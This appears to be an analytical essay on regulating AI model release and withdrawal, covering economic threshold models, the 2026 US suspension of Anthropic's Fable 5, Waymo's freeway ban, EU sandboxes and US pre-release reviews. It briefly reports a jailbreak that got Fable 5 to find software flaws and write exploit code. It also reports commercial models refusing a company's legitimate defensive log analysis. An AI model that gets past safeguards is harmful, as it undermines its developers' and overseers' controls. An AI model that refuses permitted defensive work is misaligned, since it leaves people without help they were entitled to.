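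These percentages depend on the chosen assumptions, so they don't show that publishing weights is usually right. Controlled access was best in only 8% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions, and in 32% with a wider range. The more useful finding is that controlled access does better when there are many casual criminals to deter, while open weights do better when many independent defenders would actually use the model to repair things.

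Open-weight models from other developers can also shorten a window. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers needed five and a half months on average to get a substitute, λ would be about 2.2, and the chance of a head start from a six-month window would fall from 52% to 42%. The estimate is only a rough guide to λ, because a model that matches another on tests may not give an attacker everything they need. Once a hostile state has an equivalent model, withholding another does not reduce that state's abilities, though it may still stop less capable criminals.

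Open weights can help defenders in ways that a hosted model can't. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Doing so also kept the sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted open-weight model in reserve and that hosted services keep their safeguards.

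Some defenders can't run a model even when its weights are public. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after launching it as a hosted service, and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A small hospital can download the weights but probably can't run the model, while a well-funded attacker can.

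## Withdrawal after release

A developer can time a release carefully and still be wrong about the model. In the second stage of the two-stage policy, the regulator can withdraw a system that fails its test, but some harms become apparent only after a system has passed and millions of people are using it. The regulator then has to decide how much evidence of harm justifies withdrawing it.

### Different thresholds for approval and withdrawal

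*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society. Before release, experiments cost money and everyone sees the results. After release, learning continues at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, but society suffers harm if the product is bad. The regulator updates q, the probability that the product is good, as evidence arrives.

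The best policy has three thresholds. Before release, the regulator abandons the product if q falls to s\*, approves it if q rises to S\*, and asks for more testing in between. After release, it withdraws the product if q falls to z\*, which lies between the other two. When q is between z\* and S\*, the regulator therefore keeps a released product on the market but asks for more testing of an unreleased one.

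In the model, withdrawal is final and ends all learning, so keeping a doubtful product on the market has some value as a source of information. Solving the equations gives the withdrawal threshold as odds:

z\*/(1 − z\*) = [η/(1 + η)] × (loss if bad / gain if good).

The last ratio is the odds at which the product breaks even. The number η is positive, so the regulator always waits until the odds are below break-even before withdrawing the product. Because η shrinks as evidence arrives faster after release, the regulator waits longer when it is learning quickly.

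Suppose a good AI model brings society a gain of 10 a year and a bad one a net loss of 40, so a model breaks even when q is 80%. Models become obsolete after a year on average, testing costs 0.5 a year, and a year of evidence typically shifts the odds by a factor of two or three, both before and after release. These assumptions make η equal to 1 and give the following thresholds.

| Decision | If withdrawal is impossible | If withdrawal is possible |
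|---|---|---|
| Abandon testing | q below 44% | q below 41% |
| Approve | q above 88% | q above 84% |
| Withdraw | never | q below 67% |

The option to withdraw a product lowers the standard for approving it because the regulator can reverse a mistaken approval. The change is modest here, and it is justified only if the regulator is able and willing to withdraw the product. Otherwise, the regulator should use the stricter standard.

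The 67% threshold is surprisingly tolerant. At that point, the regulator accepts an expected loss to society of almost 7 a year to keep learning about the model. That makes sense only if most of the evidence comes from public use and a withdrawn model can't return. If investigators can learn just as much while a model is suspended, and restoring it is easy, the regulator should suspend it as soon as q falls below 80%.

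### Liability, withdrawal powers or prior approval

A regulator with these thresholds still has to influence the firm, which decides how much testing to pay for. In Henry and colleagues' model, an unregulated firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so it launches at once and never withdraws. The best remedy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people outside the firm.

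If the firm collects the whole benefit, full liability is enough, as it was in Guerreiro and colleagues' model when everyone agreed about the risk. But suppose the developer in the example earns only 6 of the 10 that a good model is worth. Under full liability it would still bear the whole loss of 40 from a bad model, so it would break even only at an 87% chance that the model is good, instead of 80%. It would give up on testing too soon, launch too late and withdraw too readily.

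A court could reduce the damages so that the developer loses only 24 a year on a bad model. The developer would then withdraw at the right point, because its gain and its loss would both be 60% of society's. But with less at stake, it would test too little and launch too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that liability should be less than full compensation whenever some of the benefit goes to others.

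A power to order withdrawal works differently, because the firm keeps what it earns before the order. The firm therefore tests more than it would under liability that led to withdrawal at the same point. It also tends to launch earlier if withdrawal seems distant. If withdrawal seems closer, the firm may delay its launch to gather more favourable evidence and so stay on the market longer.

Prior approval lets the regulator set the thresholds for both approval and withdrawal, but the firm can still give up on testing. When little of the benefit goes to others, firms persist too long with poor products, and the best policy adds some liability to discourage them. When much of the benefit goes to others, firms give up too soon, so the regulator should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient than they would ideally be.

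Henry and colleagues find this pattern in existing regulation. Ordinary consumer products are regulated mostly through liability, aircraft through liability and fairly lenient certification, and medicines through strict trials, with few successful lawsuits. This fits their theory, but three industries are weak evidence, and the researchers used their own judgement to rank the products' wider benefits.

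AI could favour either liability or prior approval, depending on how much of its value to users the developer collects as payment. In the earlier worked example, the developer collected everything that users were willing to pay, which favours liability, but many chatbots are free or cheap compared with their value, which favours prior approval. The model also assumes that everyone sees the same evidence. If developers can hide bad news, removing liability also removes one of their reasons to act on it.

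### When to promise not to reopen an approval

The threat of withdrawal can also stop a useful product from ever appearing. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study a regulator that learns a product's true effect only after release. Withdrawing the product at that point costs the firm k. The regulator orders withdrawal if the future harm is greater than k, and otherwise leaves the product on the market, even if it regrets approving it.

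Suppose a specialised AI tool has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to society in each period and a 30% chance of causing a net loss of 12. The later period counts twice as much as the first. The developer earns 1 per period either way, and closing the tool down would cost it 10.

If the tool is harmful, the regulator will withdraw it, because the future harm of 24 exceeds the closing cost of 10. The developer therefore expects to earn 1 in the first period and 1.4 in the second, and to lose 3 from closing down. This is an expected loss of 0.6 overall, so the developer never launches the tool, and society gets nothing.

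If the regulator promises never to reopen its approval, the developer launches and society's expected gain is 10.2. If the regulator instead keeps the power to withdraw and pays the developer slightly more than 2 if it withdraws approval, the developer still launches and society's expected gain rises to 14.4.

A promise not to reopen an approval is therefore worth considering only if the product is expected to do good, the threat of withdrawal would stop the launch, and compensation is impossible. A small company making a tool for hospitals might meet these conditions, but a large developer with a popular chatbot is much less likely to, because it has plenty to gain from even a few months on the market.

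Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a milder promise by the regulator to withdraw a product only if it proves particularly harmful. This keeps some protection, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the regulator had kept its word, because they can easily see whether it has reopened a case but not exactly how strict it was.

Firms can also protect themselves by making withdrawal more expensive. In the example, the regulator would leave even the harmful tool on the market if closing it down cost 25. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp after buying it, making a later break-up costlier. An AI developer could similarly build its model into a customer's payroll, records and security systems. Some integration is simply good service, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the developer meant to make withdrawal harder.

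### What withdrawal can stop

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. This stops new use, but a rival that has already collected enough of the model's answers can still train its own model on them.

A model is harder to withdraw without disruption when it is built into other companies' products. If the developer cuts off access, the harmful use may stop, but so may a customer-service line or a tool that checks medical records. Each company has to find a replacement, test it and perhaps rewrite its software. The regulator may therefore need to give companies time to switch, during which the harm can continue.

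Once people have downloaded a model's weights, an order to withdraw it mostly affects those who obey the law. Suppose a published model brings 10 of benefit and 14 of harm, a net loss of 4. If an order ends 80% of the beneficial use but only 20% of the harm, the benefit falls to 2 and the harm to 11.2, for a net loss of 9.2. The order makes things worse, even though the model should never have been released. The R Street Institute similarly says that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints.

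### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

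The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. According to Just Security, the department has used them fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China. However, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

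The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the law establishes that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but users of a hosted model never receive its weights or code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

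The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though skilled people can sometimes work out its source code. The government would have a much stronger argument for controlling the weights themselves. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

The government gave little explanation. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carries out the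 government's own assessments of advanced models. He also confirmed that no other government departments had carried out a review, and said that none was required.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had strong reasons to want the models released again, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts the results.

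If Anthropic's account is right, the discovery should barely have changed anyone's view of Fable 5's safeguards. Suppose officials initially saw a 10% chance that the safeguards were seriously weak. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, so suppose somebody would find one 95% of the time if the safeguards were weak and 80% of the time if they were strong. Finding one would then raise the officials' estimate from 10% to only about 12%. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding one was 30% with weak safeguards and 1% with strong ones, finding it would raise their estimate from 10% to 77%.

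Officials may have had other evidence, and they could reasonably have wanted a short pause while they checked. That would have been a better case for the order than the one they made, because a brief suspension is much less disruptive than a permanent withdrawal. It would also have required them to say what they were checking and when they would decide.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company had also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

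It is unclear which of these changes mattered most. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fortune (2026) reports that he also described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the classifier fixed a fairly small problem, and the promises may have done more to end the dispute.

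Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but its other users waited longer. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though few could have come to depend on it in three days, and users still had the company's older models. The defenders who had Mythos 5 probably lost more, because they had it for its cybersecurity abilities. A lasting drawback is that the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Nobody seems to have estimated the total losses.

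### Waymo and partial withdrawal

California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was much narrower. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways because they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", but city service continued. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic.

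California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving covers both carrying passengers and testing without a driver, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, though California's order didn't require it. It had offered freeway service in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

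The company had already halted freeway rides once that year. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that it also recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. If all 13 incidents had happened in one month, the rate would be about one incident per 23,000 passes through a zone. But the daily count isn't limited to closed freeway zones, where the incidents occurred, so the rate there was probably much higher. The problem's return after the recall is stronger evidence than the first 13 incidents alone, because it suggests that the first repair didn't work.

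Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Waymo also said the latest freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The DMV's decision is consistent with these figures, because an average over all driving can hide a serious fault in one setting. A car that enters a closed work zone may meet people on foot who aren't expecting traffic. But a complete ban could have been a mistake. If Waymo's analysis is right, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes over a distance in which its cars have 18, so taking the cars off city streets could have increased injuries if passengers had switched to ordinary taxis.

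A partial withdrawal also lets the company keep learning. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). California had earlier set a similar condition for another company, Pony.ai, requiring a safety driver when it restored the company's permit after a crash, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

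The DMV could be this precise because Waymo's cars can detect which road they are on. The Commerce Department's order was also partial as written, since it did not cover American users, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. A regulator that wants to use partial withdrawal should therefore find out before release which users, places or functions a developer can block.

### Evidence and the burden of proof

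Evidence for withdrawing a system should show how much harm it adds to what would happen without it. The Waymo incidents meet this test fairly well, because a competent human driver would rarely enter a closed freeway. The Amazon report seems to fail it, because weaker models could do the same things. After the June episode, Anthropic proposed that developers score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. These criteria are sensible, but a government shouldn't let developers alone decide the scores.

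A longer withdrawal should also require stronger evidence. In the earlier example, society loses about 0.5 if the regulator wrongly suspends a good model for 19 days, but 10 if it wrongly withdraws the model permanently. A regulator can therefore justify a short suspension on evidence that would be too weak for a permanent ban, provided it uses the time to investigate.

If the investigation is inconclusive, the product must either stay on the market or be banned without proof of harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study a regulator that can investigate a product only after launch. They assume that the regulator cares more about consumers than about profits, which makes it too ready to ban products. They find that it should need proof to ban a product whose expected harm is moderate, but not one whose expected harm is very large.

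A rule that keeps a product on sale whenever its harm is unknown gives the firm no reason to look for the harm, because finding it can only lead to a fine. Figueroa and colleagues show that a regulator may have to accept some otherwise inefficient bans to make firms investigate. Their analysis mainly concerns products that firms can't easily change, such as asbestos. AI developers can often add a safeguard or remove a function, so suspending a product until the developer fixes a specified fault may give them a reason to investigate without a permanent ban.

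For most harms, the regulator should have to publish its evidence soon after a suspension begins and restore the system if that evidence doesn't justify the suspension. The developer should have to prove its case only when the possible harm is extreme, or when it has already failed to fix the same fault. On that basis, California was right to make Waymo show that it had corrected its cars. The Commerce Department's secret letter left Anthropic to answer a charge that the government hadn't properly explained.

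### Whether regulators will use the power

Withdrawing a system becomes more disruptive as people build their work around it, so regulators may become less willing to act just as a mistake becomes more harmful. Aviation may be an example. Henry and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator rarely grounds aircraft. They cite the DC-10, grounded in 1979 after a crash that killed more than 270 people, and more recently the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded after two crashes. They interpret this restraint as consistent with a good lenient policy. But the regulator could equally be reluctant to disrupt airlines, and there have been too few groundings to tell which explanation is right.

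The June order shows that a government will sometimes act quickly against a very popular AI product. It may also have made the threat of such orders more credible. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in that month's executive order. But the June order was fairly easy to issue in one respect, because Fable 5 was new and Opus 4.8 was still available. It would have been much harder after two years, if hospitals and banks had rebuilt their systems around Fable 5 and had nothing to replace it.

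Regulators can prepare for that situation when they approve a system. The FCA required every firm in its sandbox to have a plan for closing down its test, and an AI regulator could ask for a similar plan before a wide release. Developers could keep an older model ready as a substitute, and hospitals and banks could practise switching to it. These preparations would cost money and might never be needed, but they would reduce the disruption that a regulator has to weigh against the harm.

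## Sandboxes and pre-release reviews in law

In the theory of Guerreiro and colleagues, one regulator orders a limited test, reads the result and then releases or withdraws the system. Few real regulators have all these powers. Five questions help show how close a legal regime comes to the theory: who must take part, who does the testing, what result counts as a pass, who decides on release, and who can withdraw the system afterwards. The table gives short answers for the theory and for the main regimes in force or in use in late 2026.

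| Regime | Who must take part | Who tests | What counts as a pass | Who decides on release | Who can withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage policy (theory) | Any developer whose system has an expected harm above its benefit | A limited number of real users | Benefit at least equal to harm | The regulator | The regulator |
| EU sandboxes | Nobody | The developer, under supervision | No fixed standard | The developer, once it meets the ordinary legal requirements | National authorities |
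| US federal framework | Officially, nobody | Government agencies | Unpublished | Officially, the developer | Unclear |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large developers | The developer, with outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | None | The developer | No specific power |
| China | Providers of most public generative AI services | The developer, then officials | Published scores on sets of test questions | The internet regulator | The internet regulator |

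### The European Union's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. Under Article 57, a sandbox is a controlled setting where a company can develop, train and test an AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market, though no company has to enter one.

To enter a sandbox, a company first agrees a plan with the national authority, setting out what the company will do, for how long and under what conditions. The plan can include trials with real users. The authority then supervises the work and advises on legal requirements and on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a serious risk appears and the company can't reduce it, the authority can suspend or end the test.

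When the company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons learned. Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu), the bodies that later check whether the system complies with the Act should take this report into account, to speed up the check. The European Commission can read the report only if the company agrees, and the public can see it only if both the company and the authority agree. A company can therefore keep a bad result from everyone except the authorities, whereas in the theory everyone sees the test result.

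An exit report, good or bad, doesn't determine whether a developer may release a system. Whether or not they have been in a sandbox, developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Developers mostly carry out this assessment themselves. The EU therefore requires a check before release for some systems, but it covers documents, data and design, and doesn't require the system to have had any real users.

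The national authorities that supervise the market can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system after release. This power resembles the second stage of the theory, but it is not specific to the sandbox.

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a service for businesses with new and complex legal questions. Officials help them comply, and the exit report is meant to make market access easier and faster, especially for small companies. The service is sensible, but it mainly helps businesses comply with the law, whereas a regulator using the two-stage policy is trying to find out whether the public should have the system at all.

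### Protection from fines

The EU sandbox also relaxes enforcement. A participant that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't get an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act during the test, but it stays liable for any damage to third parties. This liability provides compensation for people harmed by the test, which the theory's cap on users does not.

Protection from fines is worth much less to a start-up than to a large company. For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Yet the sandboxes give priority to small companies and are normally free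 for them. A start-up probably has more to gain from free legal advice and an official report to show customers than from protection from fines.

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three challenges: making sandboxes attractive to companies, giving national authorities enough expertise, and coordinating those authorities. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) cites a similar warning from a World Bank report on finance, that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. These problems would be worse in a compulsory scheme, because a regulator that can't supervise a few volunteers can't test every important system.

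### Article 60 and testing on the public

Article 60 of the AI Act, the part that looks most like a beta test, allows companies to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The company writes a plan that covers the test's purpose, methods, duration, location and population, and submits it to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can normally treat the plan as approved. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

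Several conditions protect the people in the test. They must generally give informed consent, and they can leave at any time. Qualified staff must oversee the test. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. It must report serious incidents, and pause or end the test if it can't deal with them immediately. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

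The requirement that the system's decisions be reversible is unusually direct for a legal rule, and it is stricter than anything in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer can look at the application again. But the requirement would be very hard to meet for a model that helps users write malicious software, because nobody can take the software back.

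Consent protects test users from internal harm, but victims of external harm usually aren't in the test and haven't consented. The company can also skip Article 60 if it can complete its conformity assessment without a public test. The article limits tests that a company wants to run, but doesn't give the authority a way to demand one.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need approval before release, so sandboxes matter least for these models, even though their harms are the most uncertain.

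### A later deadline

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* gives the new deadline for national sandboxes as 2 August 2027. The regulation also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models, set up an EU-wide sandbox, again with priority for smaller companies.

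The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that changes extending real-world testing and access to sandboxes have applied since 2 August 2026. More companies can therefore volunteer for tests, but they have less reason to enter a sandbox now, because its main benefit is help in meeting the postponed duties.

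The Commission must also set common rules on who can enter a sandbox, how the sandbox plan works and what goes into an exit report. Until more have run under these rules, the best evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from finance.

### What the evidence from British finance measures

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) examines companies that entered the FCA's sandbox in the UK. The FCA admitted companies in successive groups, so the researchers could compare how fundraising changed for companies after they entered with how it changed for companies that hadn't.

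Companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50% in relative terms, so a company with a 10% chance of raising money in a given period would now have a 15% chance. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

Cornelli and colleagues find evidence for two explanations. Investors know less about a young company than its founders do, so the FCA's willingness to supervise it reassures them. The sandbox may also reduce the expense and uncertainty of dealing with regulation. Because the FCA turns many applicants away, some of the gain might come from picking promising companies. Comparing companies that entered at different times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

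These are good results for a policy meant to promote competition, but they don't show whether the sandbox protected anyone. The study doesn't count the harmful products the FCA stopped, the customers who lost money or the safe products companies gave up because of a test. A sandbox that approved everything could also raise funding, at least until investors noticed that it wasn't screening products.

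There is some tension between using a sandbox to help companies raise money and using it to reveal harm. If investors treat entry to the sandbox as a sign of quality, a company gets much of its reward before the test has produced a result. A regulator that wants tests to reveal harm should therefore be wary of measuring success by funding. It would learn more by following the products after release and comparing their complaints, losses and withdrawals with those of similar products that never went through the sandbox.

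### The American executive order

The American government has focused on a few very capable models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three main steps for new models.

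First, government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Second, the developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days. Third, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of power suppliers, banks and other critical services.

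The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these steps. Under the order, the steps do not give anyone authority to require a licence or any other clearance before release.

The order counts the government's 30 days of review back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30, the public would wait 60 days. The order sets no limit on the partners' period. Many summaries, however, describe the 30 days as a review before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at Fenwick, for example, warns that the review could delay businesses' access to new abilities.

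The review also measures only part of what the theory requires. A test of hacking ability can show that a model might do a lot of harm, but not how much harm it would do with its safeguards on, or how that harm compares with the model's benefits. The test doesn't cover harms such as fraud, emotional dependence or help with biological weapons. Crossing the threshold only makes a model eligible for review, and the order contains no standard for passing.

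The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for attackers, which is a reason for the government to examine models on the developer's own servers where it can.

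### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before the framework existed. In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

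OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is a little weaker than government approval. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others, but accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release.

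CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

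This was closer to a beta test than Project Glasswing was. OpenAI intended from the start to release the same model widely, and it used the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they also got in the way of legitimate work. Trusted partners are quite good test users for the second question, because they have real work to do and will complain if the model refuses. Few of them will try to misuse it, so expert red-teamers had to test whether the safeguards stopped misuse.

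But OpenAI announced at the outset that it expected to release the model within weeks. Neither it nor the government published what test result would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision. If they couldn't have, the preview had no value as a test, although the partners may have used the time to repair their systems.

In the model, a 13-day delay loses little of a system's benefit. In the earlier example of an irreversible release with a 10% chance of serious harm, if the system is useful for a year, a 13-day review that keeps it from everyone is worthwhile even with only about a one-in-200 chance of revealing the true harm. If the government could fully reverse the release and would learn just as quickly from public use, the review would cause a small loss and gain nothing. A short review is therefore easy to defend for a system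 with dangerous hacking skills, but harder to defend as a routine for every new system.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In a licensing system, a company needs permission to sell its product. No American law or published rule requires this for AI models. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. The official pointed to the executive order's ban on compulsory licensing and described the meetings and tests as voluntary.

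Critics reply that companies have good reason to fear what happens if they refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps add up to a licensing regime, even though no single step creates one. The government sets secret standards, influences who gets early access, and affects when the public gets a model. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, it had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, which gave its requests to other companies much more weight.

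A right-leaning think tank shares this view with the president's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treated the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which organisations would get the latest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves. The White House again denied giving approvals.

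A rough calculation shows why a company might agree to a request it could legally refuse. By agreeing, it loses up to 13 days of public sales. If refusing could lead to a forced withdrawal of 19 days, about as long as Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable, agreeing would save sales only if the chance of withdrawal were above 68%. But a company can't know in advance how long a withdrawal will last. If it expected to lose six months of sales, a chance of about 7% would be enough to justify agreeing. An open-ended threat can therefore lead a company to comply even if officials are unlikely to carry it out.

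Just Security counters that the government couldn't lawfully have created compulsory licensing through this order, because the order cites no statute that allows it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is probably right about a formal licence, but it is less reassuring to a company launching a product next week, since even a successful lawsuit could take longer than the delay it was meant to prevent.

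The critics are largely right about the GPT-5.6 release. OpenAI wanted to launch widely, the government asked it not to, and the wide launch came only after government testing. But two cases in one month are too few to show that the whole arrangement is a licensing system, and the term makes it sound more orderly than it is. Licence applicants normally know what they must show, when they will get an answer and how to appeal. Unless the unpublished framework sets these out, AI companies know none of them for certain.

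Other critics think the order is too weak. Another article in Just Security praises the government's benchmark as the foundation for a proper system of review, but argues that leaving the review voluntary undermines it. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested in the spring that the government vet AI models "just like an FDA drug". The two criticisms are compatible, because a public law could make the review compulsory and also limit what officials can demand.

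Conner proposes something similar. Congress would give the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The executive branch would have to disclose its reasons, companies could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress could overrule it. This would bring American practice closer to the two-stage policy, because officials could act on a bad test result without relying on export law.

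### A secret framework

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the framework as a way to test models' hacking abilities, in line with the order.

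The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, another source of public evidence, while the government put the order into practice.

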